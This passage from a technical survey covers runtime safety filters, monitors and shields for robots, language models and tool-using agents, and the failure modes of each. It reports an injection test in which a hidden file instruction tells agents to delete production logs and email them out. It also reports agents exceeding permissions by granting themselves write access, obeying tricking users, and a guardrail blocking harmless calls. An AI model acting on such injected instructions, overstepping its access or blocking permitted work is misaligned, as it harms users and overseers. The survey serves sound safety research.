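| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zero violation counts show that the filter enforced the constraints it had. They would still be zero if GPT-4o had overlooked a danger, because the test counts violations only of constraints that the system itself generated. A separate test compared GPT-4o's constraints with a list of more than 50 correct ones. When the researchers asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of them, and only 29% of its answers were right. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, these figures rose to 99% and 60%, and the other 40% of its constraints were unnecessary. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it did well on their validation data, so the model may make more errors in new scenes.

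In a small study, users moving a bottle completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Violations fell from 5% of the time without the filter to none with it.

### Rules from the user and rules from the camera

A user may know of dangers that no model can infer, such as a standing desk that a robot must not drive under. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, let users state rules about such dangers in ordinary language. GPT-4o translates each sentence into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the speed limit. Each form then becomes a margin, such as the distance to the rug for "avoid the rug", or the gap between the robot's speed and the limit for "move slowly near the bed".

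A vague instruction can be satisfied in more than one way. The robot can follow "Be extra careful near the stairs" by staying away or by going slowly, so the instruction's margin is the larger of the distance margin and the speed margin. Separate rules must all hold, so their combined margin is still the smallest of their individual margins.

The filter estimates the safety value function over a short horizon by sampling possible action sequences. Feng and colleagues point out that this carries no formal guarantee, though a slow robot that can stop within a few steps rarely needs a longer horizon.

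In simulated homes and gardens, the robot kept to the user's rule in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule, and reached its goal without a violation in 60% to 92%. The lowest rate, 60%, was for vague instructions, where the robot never broke a rule but often ran out of time. GPT-4o translated 52 of 60 instructions correctly and asked for clarification on the other eight. The simulation gave the robot perfect sensors, but a real robot also followed the desk rule in a trial in a cluttered office.

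A robot in an unfamiliar building may have no user to warn it. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, have a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, infer the rules from the robot's camera. Their system, CORE, can conclude that the area around a wet-floor sign is dangerous, or that a line of traffic cones closes off the space between them. It marks points in each image as safe or unsafe and adds them up on a map of small squares. The score of a square is

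safe points / (safe points + unsafe points),

and the robot may enter only squares that score at least 0.5. A square with six safe points and four unsafe ones scores 0.6. It passes this floor but would fail one of 0.7.

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's planner tried to lead it somewhere it shouldn't go:

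| Filter | Prevented unsafe behaviour | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Rules that a language model wrote in advance | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

These figures are more informative than the zeros for the robot arm because the researchers decided beforehand which behaviour was unsafe. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials. In both tests, every failure came from a wrong rule or a rule placed in the wrong spot, not from the filter.

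In some failed runs, the rule came too late because the vision-language model detected the danger only after the robot had entered the area. In a separate test, the model took about four seconds to analyse an image. The researchers prove that at least 90% of trajectories stay safe if the model detects dangers as reliably as they assume and a new image never suddenly marks the robot's current position as unsafe.

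The safety filter can keep running before the vision-language model's answer arrives. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026), the robot's controller acts every 0.017 seconds, and the model's answers arrive after 0.158 seconds on average. The answers only adjust how cautious the filter is. The robot left 0.405 metres more room around a person than around a harmless object of the same shape.

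### Preparing for danger in advance

An aircraft that has to land at once can't wait several seconds for a language model. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning beforehand. It uses language models to list general types of failure, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and to find places where the robot could retreat. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS can identify dangerous states with a quick calculation.

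The calculation uses a text embedding, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. For each type of failure, FORTRESS measures the distance to known safe descriptions and sets a threshold that nearly all of these distances exceed. For example, if 95 of 100 safe descriptions are at least 0.4 from "worker injury", the threshold could be 0.4. A ladder at a distance of 0.5 would then count as safe, while a person on a ladder, at 0.3, would count as dangerous.

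The robot has a margin, the distance minus the threshold, for each type of failure and another for collisions. FORTRESS looks for the path with the highest minimum margin across all these dangers and every state along the way, so the per-state constraint covers meanings as well as physical distances. If that minimum is negative, FORTRESS tries another place to retreat to.

On hardware, FORTRESS took 0.011 seconds to judge a state and 1.28 seconds to plan a path on average. Its preparatory queries to language models took 4 to 16 seconds each. In a simulated city, it produced safe landing plans more often than two earlier methods.

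The embedding strongly affects how well it recognises danger. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous descriptions caught and the share of safe ones accepted. The boat and car descriptions were artificial, and the others came from a four-legged robot in a room under construction.

| Method | Boat | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI embedding | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
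| FORTRESS, Qwen2 embedding | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI embedding | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The best embedding in each column beats the language model, but a different one is best each time. A designer who chose Voyage AI for its results on boats would have got worse results on the real robot than with o3-mini, though much faster. Even the best method on that robot missed 18% of the dangerous descriptions.

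### One filter for any instruction

The systems described so far turn words into an explicit region or threshold and leave enforcement to a separate calculation. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single neural network to do both. The network takes camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box", and estimates the safety value function for that rule. If the value of the robot's proposed action is too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the original whose value is high enough.

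They tested the filter in simulation, on 50 scenes per task. One version received exact object positions, and the other had to work from images:

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
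| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |

The filter does respond to the words in the instruction. In a test with two objects, the robot touched the one it was told to avoid in 26% of runs and the other in 74%. The filter transferred only partly to objects absent from training, where collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%.

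Perception errors explain some of these failures but not all. Even when given exact positions, the robot hit a forbidden object in nearly half the runs of both collision tasks. The network has to learn from examples what the semantic safety filter calculates from a map and a model of the arm. In principle, the network can handle rules that are hard to define as regions, but so far it loses most of the reliability of enforcement.

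Training such a network also requires a score that labels each state as a failure or not. The researchers calculated it from distances in the simulator. They then tested whether vision-language models could supply the labels instead, using 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe states but only 56.4% of the failures. Two models labelled every image safe. With a floor based on such labels, the robot could knock things over and still be rated safe.

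### Who chooses the score and the floor

Engineers chose most of the numbers in these studies. The papers present the tanker's fairness floor of 0.7 and CORE's floor of 0.5 as hyperparameters, the settings researchers adjust to make an algorithm work well. But these floors also determine how much unfairness, or how much doubt about safety, other people have to accept. The tanker would have had to be fairer under a floor of 0.9, and the robot could have entered fewer squares if CORE's floor had been 0.7.

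When a score is wrong, a missing rule is harder to notice than a needless one. A needless rule makes a robot freeze or take a long detour, which people will notice and complain about, but a missing rule leaves the recorded violation rate at zero. A designer therefore has to test the score against judgements that were not used to build it, as Ravichandran and colleagues did when they decided in advance which tasks were unsafe. Under a strict floor, it makes sense to accept some needless rules in exchange for fewer missing ones. GPT-4o's answers for the robot arm showed this trade-off.

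In a private home, the person who bears the risk can often correct the score. A user who finds the robot too cautious around the sofa can change the instruction, and Feng and colleagues' system queries the user when it is uncertain. A public service affects people who want different things, so there may be no single person to ask.

In the tanker simulation, whether a state violates the floor can depend on whether the Gini index is calculated over people or villages. The researchers calculated it over people, so the village of 25 has almost no influence on the score. They could instead have counted each village once. At the start of the main run, the four villages had 0, 300, 200 and 200 litres per person. That state scores 0.94 when counted by person, which is comfortably above the floor, but 0.68 when counted by village, which is below it.

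## Can a learned safety value steer a language model?

A learned safety value can steer a language model away from many unsafe answers and some unsafe actions. In most experiments it has reduced violations without eliminating them, and researchers have tested it mainly on small models.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition adds the chosen token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice.

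A language model can also act as an agent by writing commands, such as a click on a web page. A command may take several tokens, so *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses two time scales. Every token extends the text, but the world changes only when the model produces the special token that ends a command. The safety score can then measure something in the world, such as a bank balance, instead of the wording.

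A partial text rarely makes a harmful ending unavoidable, the way a car's speed can make a crash unavoidable. A model that has started to answer a dangerous question can still decline, as long as it hasn't yet written anything harmful. It is often more useful to ask how likely the model is to go wrong if nobody intervenes. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses a learned value of this kind to stop or redirect a response. It calls a harmful ending "inevitable" once the value falls to zero, but this assumes that the model continues undisturbed, whereas the car's safety value function assumed the safest possible driving.

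### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, let V_t be the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the first t tokens, if the unfiltered model writes the rest. The designer picks a threshold c, and the filter samples the next token y from

π_c(y) = π(y) / Z if V_t ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

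Here π(y) is the model's original probability for token y, V_t is the value after adding y, and Z is the total original probability of all tokens that pass.

Suppose someone asks how to get through a locked door, and the response so far is "You should first". The table shows three possible next tokens, with c = 0.5. The last column shows the results of an older method, which multiplies each probability by e^(λV), with λ = 2, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

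| Next token | Original probability | Predicted safety | With the filter | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "call" | 50% | 0.95 | 62.5% | 72.1% |
| "find" | 30% | 0.60 | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| "force" | 20% | 0.20 | 0% | 6.4% |

The filter removes "force" and keeps the other two tokens in their original ratio of 5 to 3. Reweighting changes that ratio and still picks "force" about one time in 16. The filter changes nothing when every token passes.

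The predictions come from a small neural network that reads the language model's internal activations. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged which responses were safe.

In practice, the program draws one token and checks it. If the token fails, the program draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest predicted value, even though that is below the threshold. This happened in 68% of responses to one set of prompts at the strictest setting, and in fewer than 10% in the other settings.

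### A bound on false alarms

A higher threshold also makes the filter interfere with more responses that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if V is exact, the share of safe responses it disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the model's original chance of answering a prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts behind the safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 1/9, or 11%. A threshold of 0.2 gives about 3%.

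The proof uses the odds that the response will turn out unsafe, (1 − V_t)/V_t. Among responses that end safely, these odds stay level on average from one token to the next. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. In the example, the odds start at 1/9. V falls below 0.5 only if the odds rise above 1, nine times their starting value, so this happens in at most one in nine safe responses.

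Since a learned V can be wrong, the researchers also set the threshold from data. They run the model on fresh prompts, keep the safe responses and record the lowest predicted value in each. They then choose the highest threshold c that leaves no more than about a share α of these values below it. If later prompts are like the fresh ones, the filter disturbs at most a share α of safe responses, however bad V's predictions are, because bad predictions lead to a lower threshold. The guarantee does not limit how many unsafe responses get through.

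### Safer answers, but many interventions

The table gives results for two collections of prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Without the filter, 84% and 86% of responses were safe.

| α | HH-RLHF: safe | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69% |
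| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15% |

The filter's mildest setting made no clear difference to safety. Cutting unsafe responses on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5% required a setting that let the filter change up to 45% of safe ones. The three rival steering methods changed every response. At similar levels of safety, their responses were about as helpful as the filter's, so the filter's clearest advantage is that it leaves more responses unchanged.

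The helpfulness figures have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. The judge also had to count a refusal as unhelpful and compliance with a criminal request as helpful, so some of the lost helpfulness is an intended effect of a safety filter.

The safety figures depend on the same judge that labelled the training data. The researchers checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and agreed with 256, or 91%. A model that scores 96% with this judge could still give a fair number of responses that people would call unsafe.

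The filter occasionally made the output less safe. When a user asked about petrol bombs, the original model refused. The filter replaced a token partway through the refusal, and the text that followed described the device.

### Why a floor on predictions is weaker

A threshold of 0.9 on V sets a minimum probability that the text ends safely, whereas the floor on the water tank applied to the actual water level at every step. A partial text with a 0.9 chance of ending safely still ends badly one time in ten, and it may pass the check at many steps before it does.

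With an exact V, this gap would close by the end of the text. A finished response is either safe or unsafe, so its V is 1 or 0, and any threshold above 0 rejects a token that would complete an unsafe response. After the first step, there would also always be a permitted token, because V_t is an average over the possible next tokens and at least one of them must have a value as high as V_t. The exact filter would therefore never produce an unsafe response, which is a stronger guarantee than the chance of at least c of a safe response that Einbinder and colleagues state.

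A learned V gives no such assurance, because its value for an unsafe text can stay at 0.8 until the last word. In the experiments, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Repeated sampling can add to the problem, since a filter that rejects a token and draws up to 39 more has more chances to accept one only because the classifier overrates it.

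When an agent acts in the world, even an exact safety prediction may not keep every visited state above the floor. Suppose an agent sends a fragile parcel by a courier who breaks one parcel in twenty. The command has a 0.95 chance of ending well, so it passes a threshold of 0.9, but if the parcel breaks, no later token can undo the damage.

### Carrying a safety budget in the state

Ji and colleagues constrain the total safety cost of each response instead of its predicted chance of being safe. A separate model gives each partial response a cost of zero or more, and discounting makes later costs count slightly less. As in the earlier method, the state includes the remaining budget, which turns the limit on total cost into a limit at each step. A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

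The infinite penalty makes the limit apply to individual responses, not just to their average. If a policy had even a one-in-a-million chance of using up the budget, its expected penalty would be infinite. So if any policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy exceeds the budget with probability zero. In mathematical terms, the limit holds *almost surely*.

The practical algorithm, InferenceGuard, has to approximate this policy. It samples several candidate blocks of tokens, heavily penalizes a block if a trained network predicts that the budget will run out, and continues the search from the best blocks. If no block looks safe, it samples again, excluding at each position the tokens that the failed blocks used there.

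With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B within the limit, and all of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The other 9% or so of Alpaca-7B's responses could exceed the limit despite the almost-sure result because that result covers an optimal policy, whereas the algorithm tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a network that can be wrong.

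The same experiments show why the search has to look ahead. Ji and colleagues added the budget to methods that choose one token at a time, and it didn't help, because the budget had no effect until it ran out, and then the methods could not recover.

A budget of 10 also allows a response to contain some harmful material as long as the total cost stays within the budget, so it is not a floor. A designer could enforce a floor by giving every violation a cost of 1, setting the budget below 1 and leaving out discounting. The floor would still depend on whether the cost model detects each violation.

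### A guardrail that can take over

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues object that refusing to act can itself be dangerous. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks the model's next command, the car keeps moving towards it.

Their system, ReGuard, learns a monitor and a fallback policy. The monitor estimates Q(z, a), the lowest margin the agent will reach if it issues command a and then acts as safely as possible, where z represents what the agent has read and done so far. If Q is positive, ReGuard lets the agent's command through. Otherwise, the fallback policy replaces it with a command chosen for its high Q.

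The training recipe has four main steps:

1. The designer defines the margin by its outcome, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, or the budget minus the total in a shopping cart.
2. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reads a description of the situation. ReGuard treats the model's score for each possible token as that token's Q.
3. The model tries out commands in a simulator, using only tokens that the original model considers likely.
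4. After each command, training updates Q from the new margin, using the discounted Bellman equation for the safety value function with γ = 0.99.

Within a command, the old margin carries over from token to token without a discount, because nothing in the world has changed yet. The restriction to likely tokens keeps the model from producing gibberish. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for departing from the original model, but such a penalty would also shift Q, and ReGuard uses the sign of Q to determine when to step in.

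Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the learned guardrail always works.

#### Driving from a written description

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two obstacles. Every half second, the model reads the distances and angles as text and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. For this task, the researchers changed the equation in step 4 so that a positive Q means the car can also reach the end of the track. In the table, each system steered the car by itself:

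| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact coordinates | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The third system learned from a language model's judgments of whether each action would keep the car safe. When the researchers replaced those judgments with the choices of the exact-coordinate guardrail, the success rate rose to 81.9%, so the main problem was the language model's bad judgments. ReGuard avoided this problem by learning from actual crashes.

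ReGuard's monitor accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could keep the car safe, but also 44% of those from which the fallback failed. Accepting unsafe actions is the more serious error for a safety floor. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover. Discounting doesn't explain the error, because it can only lower Q in the version of the equation that includes the goal.

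ReGuard also served as a shield for three Llama agents with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each agent had a higher success rate with ReGuard than with a classifier modelled on Llama Guard, an existing guardrail for text. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, which can't happen with a real car. The agents succeeded no more often with the classifier than with no guardrail.

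Giving the classifier a fallback policy barely helped. The classifier had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash at the next step, so it often flagged danger too late for the car to avoid crashing.

#### Five items to remove

The paper's abstract mentions bankruptcy, but the financial experiment was a shopping cart with a budget of $50. The agent may remove up to five items before checkout. In one example, the cart holds seven items:

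$23.95, $14.47, $34.00, $68.50, $209.99, $101.99 and $16.99.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After that, it could no longer meet the $50 budget, because it had two removals left and the cheapest pair it could keep, at $34.00 and $16.99, totaled $50.99. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

Across eight starting carts, ReGuard succeeded with seven and the unmodified Llama models with four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to show much about the difference. The test checked only the total at checkout. The example cart started at $469.89, far over budget, so it would have violated a floor on every state before the agent did anything.

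Refusing to act would fail here too, because the cart would still be over budget at checkout. The case for a fallback policy is weaker when stopping is safe. A chatbot does no harm by declining to give dangerous instructions, and a fallback that acts can make its own mistakes.

#### Advice instead of control

In a third experiment, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave it the correct steering action, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% when ReGuard gave advice only if the monitor detected danger. For a driver who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but that driver still failed in 57.1% of runs.

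### Would it work on stronger models?

These studies all steered models far weaker than the strongest of late 2026. Einbinder and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. Ji and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters, and ReGuard's largest agent had 8 billion. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were used only as guardrails for comparison, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

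The token filter would disturb fewer safe responses from a safer model. If a model answers 99.9% of prompts safely, a threshold of 0.5 with an exact V disturbs only about 0.1% of safe responses. But the classifier would have far fewer failures to learn from. A training set of 120,000 responses contains about 19,000 unsafe examples at a 16% failure rate, but only 120 at a 0.1% rate.

The token filter needs the model's internal activations and control over its sampling, so a company can't add it to a model that it reaches only through a text interface. ReGuard needs only a description of the situation and the agent's proposed command, and the same trained guardrail worked with all three Llama agents. But those agents had only three steering choices, which makes a guardrail easier to transfer between them than between agents that write open-ended commands.

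For more capable agents, the simulator may be the hardest part of the method. ReGuard was trained for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps in settings where a program could measure every failure. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no simulator that gives reliable outcomes, and that each of their guardrails enforces only the safety rule it was trained on.

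## What do runtime monitors achieve for agents that use tools?

A program that checks every tool call before it runs can stop a language-model agent from breaking any rule the program can test. Whether the agent still finishes its work depends largely on what happens after a refusal. Some weak models completed several times as many tasks once a monitor made them try again, while other agents repeated the refused call until they ran out of steps. Most of these programs block calls as well as reporting them, so they are shields, though their papers usually call them monitors, guardrails, verifiers or gates.

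### Rules instead of distances

A *tool call* is text that names a function and its inputs. Software then runs the function, which might delete a file, send a message or pay a refund. The agent's state therefore includes its past calls, their results, and the files, accounts and records that its tools can change.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, store the relevant part of this state as a *trace*, a list of every tool call with its inputs, its result and some facts from the database at the time. In one of their examples, a shop's customer service agent must confirm who the customer is before it does anything with an order, and may send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card.

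Rules like these have no natural distance to a violation, so a trace scores 1 if it breaks no rule and 0 if it breaks any, and the floor is 1. A few rules do set a numerical limit from which a distance can be measured. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that may transfer only a fixed sum per day to any one recipient, so the margin is the amount it can still send that recipient that day.

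If the rules only forbid things, the agent can always keep its score at 1 by stopping, so no state makes a violation unavoidable and the monitor only needs to check the next call. The monitor must look further ahead when rules impose duties, such as closing every file that the agent opens, because then stopping can also be a violation.

### One refused call

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, enforces such rules while the model is writing. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. In one task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether agents follow a written policy, fetched the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking. Agent-C handles the same request as follows:

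1. The model proposes a call that fetches the order, and Agent-C reads the function name and inputs.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for any continuation that would satisfy every rule.
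4. There is none, because the identity check had to come first. Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the same one.
5. The model looks up the customer by email instead, which the rules allow. If the result matches the order's owner, the agent may then fetch the order.

If the model uses up its attempts, no call runs and the model receives an error message. Kamath and colleagues prove that a call approved this way never makes a compliant trace non-compliant, assuming nothing else changes the database in the meantime. For duties, the guarantee covers only runs that end properly. If the model stops with a duty outstanding, Agent-C marks the run as an error.

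With Agent-C, every model followed the formal rules in 100% of tasks. The table shows how often each model followed them without it, and how many tasks it completed without breaking any:

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules alone | Completed within the rules: alone | Completed within the rules: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Shop | 23% | 11% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 35% | 12% | 39% |
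| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

The weaker models gained most because they had broken the rules most often. Stronger models gained little on ordinary tasks but still needed the protection when users tried to trick them. In 17 shop tasks with such users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. The checks made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B.

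A perfect score here means the agent obeyed the rules as the researchers wrote them for the solver. For example, some policies require the customer's explicit approval, and the researchers added a tool that only records it. The score therefore depends partly on the model calling that tool only when the customer has agreed.

Errors can also arise in writing the formal rules, and checking a model-written plan against a mistranslated rule is of little use. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy document into formal rules, Qwen3-8B did exactly as well with them as with the handwritten ones. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

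### Telling the agent what to do instead

A refusal identifies a wrong call but doesn't help the agent find the right one. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that advice. Its running example is a company travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full.

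An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent tries to book a train without checking the distance. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distance and supplies the exact call that would check the distance. It is 700 kilometres, so the agent may fly, and it tries to book a business-class seat. MENTOR blocks that too and suggests the same flight in economy, which the agent books. If the agent had tried to finish without booking anything, MENTOR would have blocked this and reminded the agent that it still had to book the trip.

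To build this shield, three language-model agents translate the manual into temporal logic and conditions on the inputs to tool calls. They test the translation on example traces and revise it when the verdicts disagree. Software then turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment, like the game behind the water-tank shield, and marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress. If a call's inputs violate the conditions, a solver finds permitted ones. The designer builds the shield only once for each manual, but at runtime another language model must still interpret any tool results that come back as ordinary text.

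A task counted as a success only if all five of its runs passed the benchmark's own checks. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that passes 90% of independent runs would pass all five only 59% of the time.

| Model | Tasks | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Banking | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | Banking | 37% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Banking | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
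| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |

The last gain is well within the margin of error, but the other results are also gains. When a model's token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can also prevent the model from writing unsafe calls and make calls that advance the task more likely. This version helped Llama on some tasks where Llama didn't follow written advice, but it did worse than written advice for all four models tested on banking.

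Shields that gave no advice often left the agent stuck. On a task where the user wanted a forbidden business-class seat, AgentSpec, which enforces handwritten rules, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs. It didn't suggest economy, and five of the runs ended with no flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated every action as needing the user's confirmation. MENTOR avoids this kind of deadlock, but it checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to people, so Anand, Chatzi and colleagues consider it unsuitable for work that involves talking to customers.

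### One bound for every model

Companies replace their models every few months, and a safety test of the old model provides little evidence about the new one. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) therefore calculate a bound that holds for any model, however badly it behaves, as long as it can make only permitted tool calls.

They reduce the whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has confirmation. Let u_k(s) be the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state within k more calls. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has halted. Elsewhere u_0(s) = 0 and

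u_k(s) = max over permitted actions of Σ P(s′ | s, a) u_{k−1}(s′).

This recursion uses the most dangerous permitted action at each step, whereas the one for the car on ice used the safest. Unlike the probabilistic shields in Pac-Man, it therefore accounts for small permitted risks that add up over a run.

The designer doesn't know the probabilities P and has to estimate them from logs of past runs. Each estimate gets an allowance for error,

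β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)),

where n is the number of observations, k here is the number of possible results of the call, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the allowances is too small. The calculation then shifts up to β/2 of the probability towards the most dangerous results. Suppose a call has two possible results, the designer has logged it 4,000 times, R is 100 and δ is 0.05. Then β is about 0.064, so a dangerous misfire seen in 12% of cases counts as up to 15.2%.

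If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some state, the calculation assumes the worst result the designer listed as possible. The algorithm starts by permitting everything, then removes one action at a time from particular states until the bound falls within the risk budget. Halting is always permitted, so a solution always exists, though it might be a shield that permits only halting.

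Baheri and Wei first tested this on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. With a budget of 10%, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst case was 0.9%. Over 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the shield was conservative and forbade half of the available moves.

#### A file system with a hidden danger

Their second test was a simulated file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change to production files after getting confirmation. The agent could cause harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then changing or deleting production files, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The researchers built the shield from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

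Baheri and Wei's shield forbade about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and action, and an adversarial controller running under it caused no harm. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified a risk of zero because the logs contained no harm, and the same controller then caused harm every time.

They then used the shield on language models without rebuilding it. In 39 of each model's 150 episodes, the first file the model read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode.

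| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Every episode with the shield was safe, including those of three additional controllers that used the same models with more random outputs. For a single controller, 150 safe episodes imply with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of episodes are unsafe.

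The 3-billion-parameter model tended to grant itself write access before getting confirmation. After the shield blocked that call, the model got the confirmation and then often finished the task, which was possible only because the episode continued after the refusal. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the episode ended, so retries help only a model that can propose a different action.

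The certificate depends on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. If an omitted fact could shift the probabilities by 0.02 in total, the bound for a ten-call task could rise by 0.1, twice the sandbox's whole risk budget. Baheri and Wei's statistical test detected the problem when they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, but passing such a test doesn't prove that a list of facts is complete.

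### What a gate can enforce

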